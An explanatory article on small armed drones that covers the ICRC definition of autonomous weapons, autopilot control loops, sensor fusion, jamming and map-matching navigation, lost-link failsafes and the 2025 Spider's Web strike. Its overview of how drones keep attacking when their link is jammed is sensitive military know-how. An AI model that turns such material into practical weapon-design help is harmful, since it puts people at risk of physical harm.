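# Small drones with autopilot and loitering functions, and the question of meaningful human control

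## Flying, targeting and the idea of human control

A modern quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, can hold its position in a breeze with nobody touching the controls. Its autopilot, the onboard computer and software that steady the aircraft and fly it to a commanded place, detects the drift and changes the rotor speeds until the aircraft is back where it was. Armies use such quadcopters as flying cameras. Suppose an army arms one, and an operator sends it along a road with software that attacks any vehicle that looks like a truck. People call the drone "autonomous" in both uses, but when it is armed this way, the software chooses which vehicle to hit and when, as well as controlling the motors, and the operator may find out only afterwards.

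The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, distinguishes flying from targeting. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is not autonomous merely because software navigates it or "locks on" to a target somebody has already defined. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it, though governments dispute the exact wording. Such a weapon applies force only after a sensor reading matches its target profile, a stored description of shape, heat, radar signal or movement.

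The truck case is close to one of the ICRC's examples. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers runs a high risk of reacting to similarly shaped trucks in which civilians are fleeing. This can happen even if the weapon flies as intended and the vehicle does have the stored shape.

### The kinds of small drone

Four kinds of aircraft come up again and again in this debate, and they overlap.

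Camera quadcopters are often commercial models. Soldiers use them to watch the ground and direct other weapons. Some also hang grenades beneath them, and according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, flying a grenade to a target this way is easy where throwing it would be difficult. A person watches the camera feed and decides when to release the grenade.

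A first-person-view (FPV) attack drone carries an explosive charge and has a camera in its nose. The pilot, usually wearing video goggles, watches the camera feed and steers the drone into the target, destroying both. On some models, software can take over for the last part of the flight after the pilot has marked an object in the picture.

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before it strikes. Engineers developed the first ones in the 1980s to attack anti-aircraft systems. The smallest are the size of a model aeroplane and the largest are longer than a surfboard. Brookings puts endurance at about 15 minutes for the American Switchblade and up to six hours for the Israeli Harop.

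A long-range one-way drone looks like a small aeroplane and flies to coordinates stored before launch, where it crashes and explodes. The best-known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched in large numbers at Ukraine. It is about three and a half metres long, which is small only in comparison with crewed aircraft. Many writers classify it as a loitering munition, although it flies straight to a fixed point without loitering.

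These names describe shape, range and manner of attack, but they are a poor guide to who picks the target, as loitering munitions show best. A Brookings article describes them all as autonomous missiles, and cites a definition by the defence analyst Paul Scharre under which they search for targets and engage them with no human able to intervene. The Israeli Harpy fits that definition. It can search for the radars of missile batteries for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The American HARM, a homing missile for the same job, flies for about four and a half minutes and 55 miles, so the people who fire it must already have a fairly good idea of what it will hit. But the same article describes soldiers guiding the Switchblade, another loitering munition, by video before it explodes. The term "loitering munition" therefore covers both weapons that a person aims by eye and weapons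 that a radar signal sets off.

### Why one scale of autonomy misleads

One remedy is to grade machines by how autonomous they are. Engineers have had a scale for this since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people and computers might share the work of operating remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale has ten levels, described here as later writers usually summarize them. At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it lists the options, at level three it narrows them down, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it first gives the human a limited time to veto it. From level seven up it acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human afterward at level seven, does so on request at level eight, and does so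 at level nine only if its program calls for a report. At level ten it acts without regard to the human.

The scale is useful for a single decision. The step from level five to level six, for instance, is easy to overlook but matters a great deal in a weapon. If an operator gives no answer because they are distracted or their radio link has dropped, the attack stops at level five but proceeds at level six.

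Giving a whole machine a single rating can hide important differences between its functions. A quadcopter holding its position rates near the top of the scale because it corrects for every gust without offering options or asking permission. A quadcopter that attacks trucks on its own gets the same rating. A third drone might fly its own route, find a vehicle and then wait for a person to approve the strike. It rates nine or ten for flying and five for attacking, and an average of the two would not describe anything it does.

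Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked instead which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. Sheridan had also helped to draw up the ten levels. The paper divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

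For the armed quadcopter, the first stage is taking the camera picture. In the second, software compares the shapes in the picture with the stored shape of a truck. The third is deciding which match, if any, to attack, and the fourth is flying into the vehicle. An army could automate the first, second and fourth stages completely and leave the third to a person. If it then automated the third as well, it would have an autonomous weapon. The two versions would have the same airframe, the same camera and quite possibly most of the same code, and an observer on the ground could not tell them apart.

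Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who approves matches on a screen has a different job from one who searches a landscape, and may do it better or worse. A stage left to a human therefore still depends on the output of the automated stages before it.

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, applied the function-by-function approach to existing weapons. Conn (2016) reports in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that Roff compiled 284 weapon systems from public sources and coded each system as having or lacking each of about 20 capacities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Roff then combined the results into three indices: self-mobility (moving by itself), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating).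 Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had the capacities in the self-determination index.

This is good evidence that, in practice, weapons can have a lot of autonomy in one function and almost none in another. It is weaker as a count of existing weapons, because the data are a decade old and yes-or-no coding cannot record how well a function works. The sample, as Conn describes it, also covered major manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, which leaves out Israel and Turkey, both makers of loitering munitions.

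### Critical functions

The ICRC focuses on two "critical functions" of a weapon, selecting and attacking targets, which it distinguishes from functions such as flying, navigating or communicating. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a meeting with 20 states and 14 independent experts, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. The ICRC considers the human's role in these functions rather than the weapon's "degree of autonomy". Whether its maker calls it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous", a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself raises the questions of whether it can be used lawfully in the intended circumstances, whether anyone can be held responsible for a violation, and whether delegating these functions is ethically acceptable.

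The table applies the test to small drones in typical uses.

| Drone and use | What flies it | Who or what picks the target | Last human act before a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter holding position | Autopilot | No target | No strike |
| FPV drone under manual control | Pilot, with software steadying the aircraft | Pilot | Steering into the target |
| FPV drone with lock-on guidance | Software, in the last stretch | Operator | Marking the object in the picture |
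| One-way drone with stored coordinates | Autopilot | Planner | Launch |
| Quadcopter with a truck profile | Autopilot | Software that matches shapes | Activation |
| Harpy searching for radars | Autopilot | Software that matches radar signals | Launch |

Only the last two rows describe autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense. The one-way drone may fly for hours with no human contact and still fall outside the definition, because a person chose the place it will hit. The definition also has little to do with how sophisticated a weapon is. The ICRC counts landmines, which contain no artificial intelligence, as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off with no human decision at that moment.

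Some participants at the 2016 meeting thought this definition too broad a basis for regulation, because it includes weapons that states already use and regard as lawful, such as guns that shoot down incoming rockets. One wanted to judge autonomy at the level of the complete weapon. Others disagreed about whether autonomy is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The ICRC replied that a broad definition lets people study existing weapons and see which limits on their use keep them lawful, and that it had not designed the definition as a ban. That seems a fair reason to use the definition for study, but it leaves open what a treaty should cover.

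The word "select" is also a difficulty. Roff, in Conn, asks whether it means anything more than "detect". If software finds five trucks and a person picks one, the software has detected and the person has selected. The distinction is less clear if the software finds five but displays only the best match.

The decision to use force lies in a weapon's critical functions, but its other functions can also hurt people. According to the ICRC, one speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom in how it gets there. It could do civilian damage on the way by driving through a village.

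In every row of the table that ends in a strike, a human decides something, even if only to launch. Roff starts from this point in criticising the phrase "human in the loop", arguing that no one expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and go to war on its own, so we learn very little from knowing that a human is involved somewhere. The British organisation Article 36 proposed the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to control individual attacks in substance and not only in form.

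### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight an armed conflict. It applies to drones as it does to rifles, and three of its rules relate most directly to the choice of targets.

- **Distinction.** Parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight have it too.
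- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect the incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attack should bring.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also call an attack off, or break it off, once it becomes clear that the target is no military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive.

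All three require judgement about particular circumstances. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while that use lasts, and its shape is the same before, during and after. The pilot of a hand-flown drone can look at the truck just before impact, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the judgement earlier. In the ICRC's reading, whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law.

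The main forum for that disagreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its substantive rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Informal expert meetings under the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done this work since 2017. Despite the group's name, government delegations do the negotiating. The group drafts text and reports to the states parties, who decide what to do with the text.

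Both bodies work by consensus, so a single state can block a text that the majority wants. In November 2026 a CCW conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Defenders of the consensus rule answer that a treaty adopted over the objections of the main military powers would not bind those powers anyway.

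## How an autopilot stabilises a drone, holds position and follows waypoints

A quadcopter holds its position in a breeze by running several nested feedback loops. Each loop compares the aircraft's actual state with a commanded one and outputs a correction, which becomes the command for the next loop inward. Only the innermost loop changes the speed of the motors. The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot both work this way, and their published documentation is detailed enough to trace a correction from a point on the map to the rotors.

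### From rotation rate to mission list

The innermost loop controls the aircraft's rate of rotation about each of its three axes, as measured by gyroscopes. If a gust starts tipping a level quadcopter to the left at 20 degrees per second when the commanded rate is zero, the loop speeds up the left-hand rotors and slows the right-hand ones until the tipping stops.

This loop has to be fast because a quadcopter does not naturally level itself. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* gives a rate of 400 updates a second on a common family of flight computers, and ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning* describes an option for very agile aircraft that raises it to up to 4,000. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, and in that time even the slower loop makes about 80 corrections. Even an FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand all the way to impact therefore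 depends on automated stabilisation.

The next loop out controls attitude, meaning the aircraft's tilt and heading. It multiplies the difference between the commanded and estimated angles by a fixed number to get the rotation rate that the inner loop should achieve. If the aircraft should be level but leans by ten degrees, the loop commands it to rotate back, at a rate that falls as the lean shrinks.

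The velocity loop sits outside the attitude loop. An ordinary quadcopter can push itself sideways only by tilting, so that part of its thrust points sideways. According to PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, the velocity loop compares speed over the ground with the commanded speed and outputs an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt and a total thrust. The position loop sits outside the velocity loop. It compares the estimated position with the commanded position and outputs a velocity, up to a set maximum.

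These outer loops can run more slowly, since a drone takes much longer to change position than to change angle. According to Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie*, the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter that many universities use for research, runs its rotation rate and attitude loops 500 times a second and its velocity and position loops 100 times a second.

The outermost layer is the mission list, a stored sequence of waypoints and other commands. When the aircraft comes within a set distance of one waypoint, the software passes the next coordinate to the position loop. PX4's documentation describes this part of the program as considerably slower than the motion sensors, most of which deliver 250 readings a second, but gives no single rate for it.

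| Loop | What the software measures or estimates | What it commands | Typical updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate | Speed of turning about each axis | Motor speeds | 400 to 500, sometimes up to 4,000 |
| Attitude | Tilt and heading | Rotation rate | 400 to 500 |
| Velocity | Speed and direction over the ground | Acceleration, converted to tilt and thrust | About 100 |
| Position | Latitude, longitude and height | Velocity | About 100 |
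| Mission list | Distance to the current waypoint | The next position | Much slower |

### A quadcopter two metres off its point

Most of these loops use some version of the same rule:

command = (P × error) + (I × accumulated error) + (D × rate of change of error)

PID control calculates a correction from the error, which is the commanded value minus the actual one. It adds three terms, each scaled by a fixed number called a gain (P, I or D). The proportional term grows with the size of the error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually produces a strong response. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion. PX4 uses all three terms for rotation rate and velocity. Its position loop uses only the proportional term, and its attitude loop relies mainly on that term.

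Suppose a gust has pushed a hovering quadcopter 2 m east of its hold point, where it is momentarily level and motionless. The gains below are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

1. The position loop has a gain of 0.5, so an error of 2 m produces a command to fly west at 1 m/s.
2. The aircraft's actual speed is zero, so the velocity error is 1 m/s. With a gain of 3, the velocity loop commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² to the west.
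3. To accelerate at that rate without losing height, the aircraft must lean by the angle whose tangent is 3 divided by 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 17 degrees.
4. The aircraft is level, so the attitude error is 17 degrees. With a gain of 6, the attitude loop commands a rotation of about 100 degrees per second.
5. The gyroscopes register no rotation yet, so the rate loop speeds up the rotors on the east side and slows those on the west side. The aircraft tips westward and starts to move.

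All five steps happen within a few hundredths of a second, and the software then repeats them with new measurements. About a second and a half later, the quadcopter has 1 m left to go and is moving at roughly 0.6 m/s. The position loop now commands only 0.5 m/s, so the velocity error has changed sign and the aircraft leans back a degree or two to slow down. It settles to within 10 cm of the hold point after about five seconds.

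A steady wind is harder to correct than a single gust. If the wind pushes the aircraft east with an acceleration of 1 m/s², the proportional terms alone would leave it hovering 67 cm downwind, where the commanded acceleration (0.67 × 0.5 × 3) balances the wind. The integral term in the velocity loop removes this offset by adding up the difference between the commanded and actual velocity over time. While the aircraft is off its point, the position loop keeps commanding a small velocity back towards it, so the sum grows and the aircraft leans further into the wind until it is back in place.

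The derivative term can jolt the drone when an operator suddenly moves the hold point, because the error jumps and its rate of change is briefly very large. Bitcraze avoids this by calculating the term from the aircraft's measured motion, which cannot jump, rather than from the error.

A person supplied only the hold point for this calculation. The other inputs were measurements in metres, degrees and seconds, so the calculation would be the same over a wheat field or a crowd.

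### One position from several sensors

Every control loop except the innermost needs an estimate of something that no single sensor measures well. A satellite receiver gives a position anywhere on Earth, but it updates slowly and its readings jump about. Accelerometers and gyroscopes, called inertial sensors, respond at once but only to changes in motion. The autopilot can estimate height from a barometer's air pressure reading, but weather also changes the pressure, and a fall of one hectopascal looks like a climb of about eight metres. A magnetometer gives a compass heading, but heavy electric currents on board can distort it. A downward-facing camera can measure how fast the ground moves across the picture, and the software multiplies this by height to get ground speed.

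PX4 combines the readings in an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating something from several imperfect measurements. The filter alternates between two steps. In the first, it uses the inertial sensors to predict where the aircraft has moved since the last estimate. In the second, it corrects the prediction when another sensor delivers a reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

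K lies between 0 and 1 in simple cases like this one, and depends on how uncertain each figure is. Suppose the prediction puts the aircraft 10 m east of its starting point, give or take 2 m, and the satellite receiver puts it at 12 m, give or take 1 m. K is the square of the first uncertainty divided by the sum of both squares, 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 11.6 m. Its uncertainty is about 0.9 m, smaller than either of the original uncertainties.

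The same process lets the filter estimate sensor errors. If the inertial prediction keeps ending up slightly north of the satellite position, the most likely cause is a small constant error in an accelerometer, and the filter starts to subtract it. PX4's filter estimates such errors in the gyroscopes, accelerometers and magnetometer, along with the wind and the height of the ground. It compares the barometer with satellite height in much the same way. Because some readings arrive later than others, the filter also keeps a short record of past sensor data and matches each reading to the time it was taken.

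Under good conditions, an ordinary satellite receiver locates a drone horizontally to within about 0.8 m, according to PX4's figures, and the filter smooths out much of the remaining jitter. But the receiver is usually the only one of these sensors that measures where on Earth the drone is. Most of the others measure its movement or orientation, and the barometer measures only height.

### Drift, jamming and maps

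When satellite signals disappear, the filter can still predict, but it has nothing to correct its horizontal position against. Navigators call this dead reckoning, and its errors accumulate. If the estimated velocity is wrong by a constant 0.5 m/s, the position error grows by half a metre every second:

0.5 m/s × 600 s = 300 m after ten minutes

With inertial sensors alone, the position error grows faster still, because the velocity error also increases. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a velocity error of 0.5 m/s after 50 seconds and 6 m/s after ten minutes. The position error is half the acceleration error times the square of the time, which comes to 1,800 m after ten minutes. A camera that measures speed over the ground, or a sensor that measures airspeed, keeps the velocity error from growing in this way. The position error then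 increases only in proportion to time, as in the 300 m example, but still without limit.

The operator may not see any of this. The aircraft flies until its *estimated* position matches the waypoint, so a screen that plots only the estimate shows it arriving at the waypoint. In a city, a 300 m error could put it several streets away. An operator who can see the camera feed may notice that the buildings don't match those at the intended location.

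Matching camera images to a map limits drift in the position estimate. The aircraft carries aerial or satellite pictures with known coordinates. Software adjusts a camera photograph of the ground for height and heading, then looks for the part of the stored picture that fits it best, usually near the filter's current position estimate. The filter uses the coordinates of the best match as another position measurement. If the software finds a good match every 30 seconds, a velocity error of 0.5 m/s can add only about 15 m of position error between matches.

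American cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored pictures in the 1980s, and computers that can do this are now small and cheap enough for a small drone. The method works poorly over open water, fresh snow and large uniform fields, which offer little to match. Darkness and low cloud hide the ground from an ordinary camera, and a map made before a bombardment may no longer resemble the town.

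Jamming is the main reason that military drones have adopted camera-based navigation, which needs no outside signal. Satellite signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter on the same frequencies can drown them out. A more elaborate transmitter can imitate them and produce a false position, which is called spoofing. Russia and Ukraine both jam and spoof signals on a large scale. Civilian software has had to deal with the same problem. PX4 includes checks meant to protect against "malicious or erroneous" satellite signals, and these can exclude satellite data that conflict with the other sensors. At the project's 2025 developer conference, Marco Hauswirth of the software company Auterion gave a talk on when a filter should use, reset to or reject a source of data.

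Map matching software recognises the ground below and gives the filter a coordinate. A match does not select a target or cause the aircraft to attack anything. The hardware is more of a concern than the image recognition, because a drone that can match images to a map already carries a camera and a fairly capable processor, and software for recognising vehicles needs much the same equipment. Jamming can therefore lead an army to buy most of what it would need for automated targeting, even if it only wanted its drones to find their way.

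### What the standard flight modes need

Pilots choose among these loops by selecting a flight mode. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists 25 modes for multirotors and helicopters, about ten in regular use, and PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* has a similar but shorter list. The modes differ mainly in how many of the loops take their commands from software rather than from the pilot's sticks.

| Function | Name in PX4 | Name in ArduPilot | What a person supplies |
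|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | Stabilized | Stabilize | Tilt, turning and throttle, continuously |
| Hold | Hold | Loiter | The place to stop |
| Circle | Orbit | Circle | A centre and a radius |
| Mission | Mission | Auto | The list of waypoints and actions |
| Return | Return | RTL (return to launch) | Usually the take-off point |

In stabilise mode, only the two inner loops run. The pilot's stick sets an angle and the software holds it. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft levels itself, but it can still drift with the wind because the velocity and position loops are off. Hold mode adds both loops, so the aircraft stops and stays over one place, as in the worked example.

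The software makes a drone circle by moving the commanded position steadily around a ring. In PX4, the operator sets the centre and initial radius from a ground station, and the aircraft's nose always points inward, which is useful for filming a building. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle to wait. In ArduPilot's *LOITER Mode*, it circles the point where the pilot switched the mode on and holds the height it had at that moment. "Loiter" is an ordinary word for waiting in one place, and civilian pilots used it in this sense long before most people had heard of loitering munitions. The autopilot needs a point and a radius to loiter, but searching for something to attack takes additional software.

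In a mission, the autopilot follows a stored list of commands. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* lists all the commands a mission may contain. Some tell the aircraft to fly to a waypoint, wait, change speed, take off, land, return, or jump back to an earlier line to repeat part of the route. Others take photographs, point the camera at a stored location, lower a winch or open a gripper. A delivery drone can therefore put down a parcel with nobody touching the controls, but the person who wrote the list chose the place beforehand. Before the flight, the software checks the list for certain mistakes, such as a waypoint outside a permitted area. If the aircraft is still in the air when the list ends, it holds position.

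The commands in the list let an operator enter a latitude, a height or a number of seconds, but none accepts a type of object, such as a truck, as input. The documentation uses the word "target", which can mislead readers who know it from the debate about weapons. In PX4's description of a mission, the "current target" is the next waypoint, and in ArduPilot's description of attitude control, the "target angle" is the tilt the drone is meant to reach.

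Return mode needs the least input from the operator. PX4 makes the aircraft climb to a safe height, fly to its take-off point or another stored safe place, and land. Operators can set the mode to start automatically if the radio link fails.

In PX4's Follow Me mode, the aircraft follows a beacon that transmits its own position, and ArduPilot has a mode for following another vehicle. Both modes work from a stream of changing coordinates. If the person carrying the beacon hands it to someone else, the drone keeps following the beacon, because nothing on board distinguishes one person from another. Following an object that an operator has marked in a camera image is a different function, which requires software that can find the same object in each new frame.

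PX4 and ArduPilot each have a mode in which the aircraft follows commands from another computer, called Offboard in PX4 and Guided in ArduPilot. Researchers use it for experiments, and surveyors can use it to adjust a route in flight. The control loops work the same way whether the commanded position comes from a person, a stored list or a program that recognises vehicles. The autopilot therefore needs no representation of a target, but an aircraft with an ordinary autopilot may have one elsewhere on board. Finding out whether it does requires examining the software that supplies the commands.

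### Autonomous flight in civil aviation law

PX4 lists Hold, Return, Mission and Orbit as "autonomous" modes, but European law would normally call these flights automatic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which governs civilian drone operations, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that flies a mission of fifty waypoints without pilot input is therefore not operating autonomously if the pilot can take over. In PX4, the pilot can by default take over by moving the sticks firmly, and ArduPilot's *Auto Mode* lets the pilot retake control at any time by changing the flight mode.

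A flight does not become autonomous just because the radio link drops, although a literal reading of the European definition would suggest that it does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) includes guidance that excludes phases of flight in which the pilot has lost the ability to intervene because of an emergency procedure or a broken connection. The same guidance defines an automatic operation as one that follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot remains able to intervene at any time. Britain kept the European definition after leaving the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, states that a drone that automatically returns home after losing its command link is not conducting an autonomous operation. The classification therefore depends on how people have arranged the flight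 as a whole.

EASA's public FAQ page, *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, describes an autonomous drone differently, as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention and uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. This describes the machine's abilities, whereas the regulation is concerned with what the pilot is able to do. A very capable drone therefore fits the FAQ's description even if a supervisor can override it, but it is not autonomous under the regulation. The reverse is true of a crude drone that has no radio and simply flies a fixed course. Where the two differ, the regulation prevails because it is the law.

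The classification matters because EASA does not allow autonomous drones in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. They can fly in the two stricter categories, where authorities can examine the particular operation or certify the aircraft.

In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that advises on law reform, recommends keeping this test even as automation improves. It acknowledges that the test makes it hard for an operation to count as autonomous and easy for one to count as remotely piloted. Some companies and other respondents had suggested a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for somebody who oversees several aircraft and steps in only when something goes wrong. The Commission answers that such a person is already a remote pilot, because being able to intervene is enough, even if they seldom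 do. Its main reason is accountability. The law gives many duties to the pilot, and with a clear dividing line everyone knows who has them. Once an operation is autonomous, responsibility shifts towards the operator, which is often a company.

That is a sensible purpose for an air safety rule, because the main dangers are collisions and crashes, which a person who can change the aircraft's course can often prevent. But the test does not cover who or what chooses a target. Although civil drone rules do not govern military flights, applying the test to the weapons described earlier would give odd results. If a soldier could call the truck-attacking quadcopter back at any moment, the soldier would count as a remote pilot and the flight would not be autonomous, even though the quadcopter is an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. The flight of a one-way drone with stored coordinates and no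 radio link would be autonomous under the civil test, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

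## Lost radio links and attacks on preset coordinates

If a drone receives no signal from its operator for a set time, its autopilot starts a failsafe, a response that someone stored before take-off. Civilian autopilots commonly offer four failsafes: fly home, land, hold position, or continue the mission. A survey company chooses among them for safety and convenience, but on an armed drone the choice determines whether anyone can still cancel the attack.

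| Stored response | What the aircraft does | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to a stored safe place | It stops, though the operator can order it again if the link recovers |
| Land | Comes down where it is | It stops, but a live warhead may be left on the ground |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | It waits until the link recovers or the battery runs low |
| Carry on | Flies the rest of the stored mission | It goes ahead, and nobody can cancel it |

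Only the last response treats the operator's silence as consent, as at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Drone owners can have ordinary reasons to choose "carry on" for when the link drops. A drone inspecting the far side of a hill may lose its link for twenty seconds, and its owner doesn't want it to fly home each time. Armies have a stronger reason, because a jammer would be a nearly complete defence if every lost link ended an attack.

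The link is also likely to fail near the end of an attack, even if nobody jams it. The radio signals that small drones use travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. For an operator at ground level, the limit is approximately:

distance in km = 3.57 × √(height of the drone in metres)

Line of sight extends 36 km for a drone at a height of 100 m but only 8 km at 5 m, and hills, trees and buildings usually reduce both figures. A drone diving at a vehicle can therefore lose contact in its last seconds, just when its camera would give the clearest view of who is there. Defenders also tend to put jammers around the targets they expect the enemy to attack.

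An army can set separate failsafes for the flight and for the weapon. It could let a drone fly on without a link but keep the warhead from arming until an operator confirms the attack. The operator could still cancel the attack, but the enemy could also stop it by jamming the confirmation.

### Fibre-optic control

Another way to counter jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it as it flies. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles through wires for decades, and Russian and Ukrainian forces have used fibre-optic FPV drones in large numbers since 2024.

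Radio jammers don't affect the signal of a drone controlled through a glass fibre, and the signal doesn't fade when the drone descends behind a building. The pilot usually has a clear picture until impact and can steer away in the last second if a civilian appears. Jamming often pushes armies towards more automation, but it has also led them to use these drones, which keep a person in control for longer.

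The length of the spool limits the range of a fibre-optic drone, typically to 10 to 20 km, though some spools are longer. The spool's weight also leaves less capacity for the warhead or battery. If the fibre snags on a tree or breaks, the drone needs a stored response, just as a radio-controlled drone does when it loses its link. Fibre-optic control cannot be used for a target 1,000 km away.

### Five hours to a fixed point

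A long-range one-way drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a planner chose its target coordinates. But on a basic model with no camera or return link, nobody sees the site when the drone arrives.

A one-way drone of the Shahed type cruises at about 185 km/h:

1,000 km ÷ 185 km/h = 5.4 hours, or about 5 hours 24 minutes

A steady headwind of 30 km/h would lengthen the flight to about six and a half hours, and a route around air defences would add more. If a planner sends the drone to an empty warehouse at two in the morning, the drone may arrive after the day shift has started work. A truck-mounted missile launcher may have driven away by the time the drone arrives, in which case the drone will hit whatever is now at those coordinates.

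A simple model helps to compare this with other weapons. Suppose people turn up at a site at random, on average once every ten hours, and then stay. The chance that at least one person arrives during the flight is:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.1 × flight time in hours)

| Weapon | Distance | Flight time | Chance that somebody arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way drone at 185 km/h | 1,000 km | 5.4 hours | 42% |
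| Cruise missile at 880 km/h | 1,000 km | 1.1 hours | 11% |
| Artillery shell | 25 km | About 75 seconds | 0.2% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because real arrivals follow shifts, school hours and curfews. They also apply only if somebody checked the site at launch. If the planner relied on a satellite picture that was a day old, the chances become 95% for the drone, 92% for the cruise missile and 91% for the shell. The relevant delay runs from the last time anyone looked at the site until the impact, so a slow weapon and old intelligence both lengthen it. For some attacks, the age of the intelligence will matter more than the speed of the weapon.

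One can argue that such drones raise no new question, because a person chooses the place, as with a cruise missile or a shell, and the weapon goes there without searching for other targets. Even the unattended flight has a precedent. In 1944 Germany launched V-1 flying bombs at London, each with a simple autopilot and a device that measured the distance flown, and nobody could recall them after launch.

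That argument is right about who picks the target, but weaker on whether anyone can call off the attack. Once a shell is fired, the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful has little practical effect, because there is barely time to learn anything new. During a drone's five-hour flight, an army may well learn from another drone or an informant that a bus full of evacuees has stopped at the site. If the drone has no link, the army will know for hours that the attack has become unlawful and be unable to stop it.

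An ordinary shell cannot be recalled, but a drone that flies for hours can carry a satellite or mobile phone link that would make recall possible. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile can already receive a new target in flight, and Ukrainian officials have reported finding cameras and mobile modems in some Russian Shahed-type drones. Leaving out the link is therefore a decision about cost, weight and jamming. Low prices also let an army launch hundreds of drones in a night, which leaves planners less time to check each site. Relying on a judgement made at launch is an old problem, but slow, cheap drones make it considerably worse. The legal dispute over whether such a judgement can be enough also applies to other weapons.

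### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small quadcopters that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The quadcopters flew out of wooden cabins on the trucks after the cabin roofs opened by remote control. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation, called Spider's Web, used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators.

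Accounts of the damage differ widely. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. Reuters reported that US officials estimated about 20 had been hit, about 10 of them beyond repair. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks in five regions but said aircraft had caught fire in only two, Murmansk and Irkutsk.

The technology outlet 404 Media reported that the drones ran the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. Chris Anderson, who helped start the project, recognised the software in footage of the attack. This is good evidence for the drones in the footage, but it doesn't establish what software all 117 drones carried or how the SBU had modified it.

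According to press reports, the pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. An autopilot helps on such a connection because commands and pictures arrive late. With a delay of half a second, a drone moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m before it responds. A pilot who had to balance the aircraft by hand would probably crash it, but an autopilot keeps it steady between commands.

A few days after the attack, the SBU said that the drones had combined manual control with artificial intelligence. It said that some had lost their signal and then used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads had detonated automatically after making contact with a designated target.

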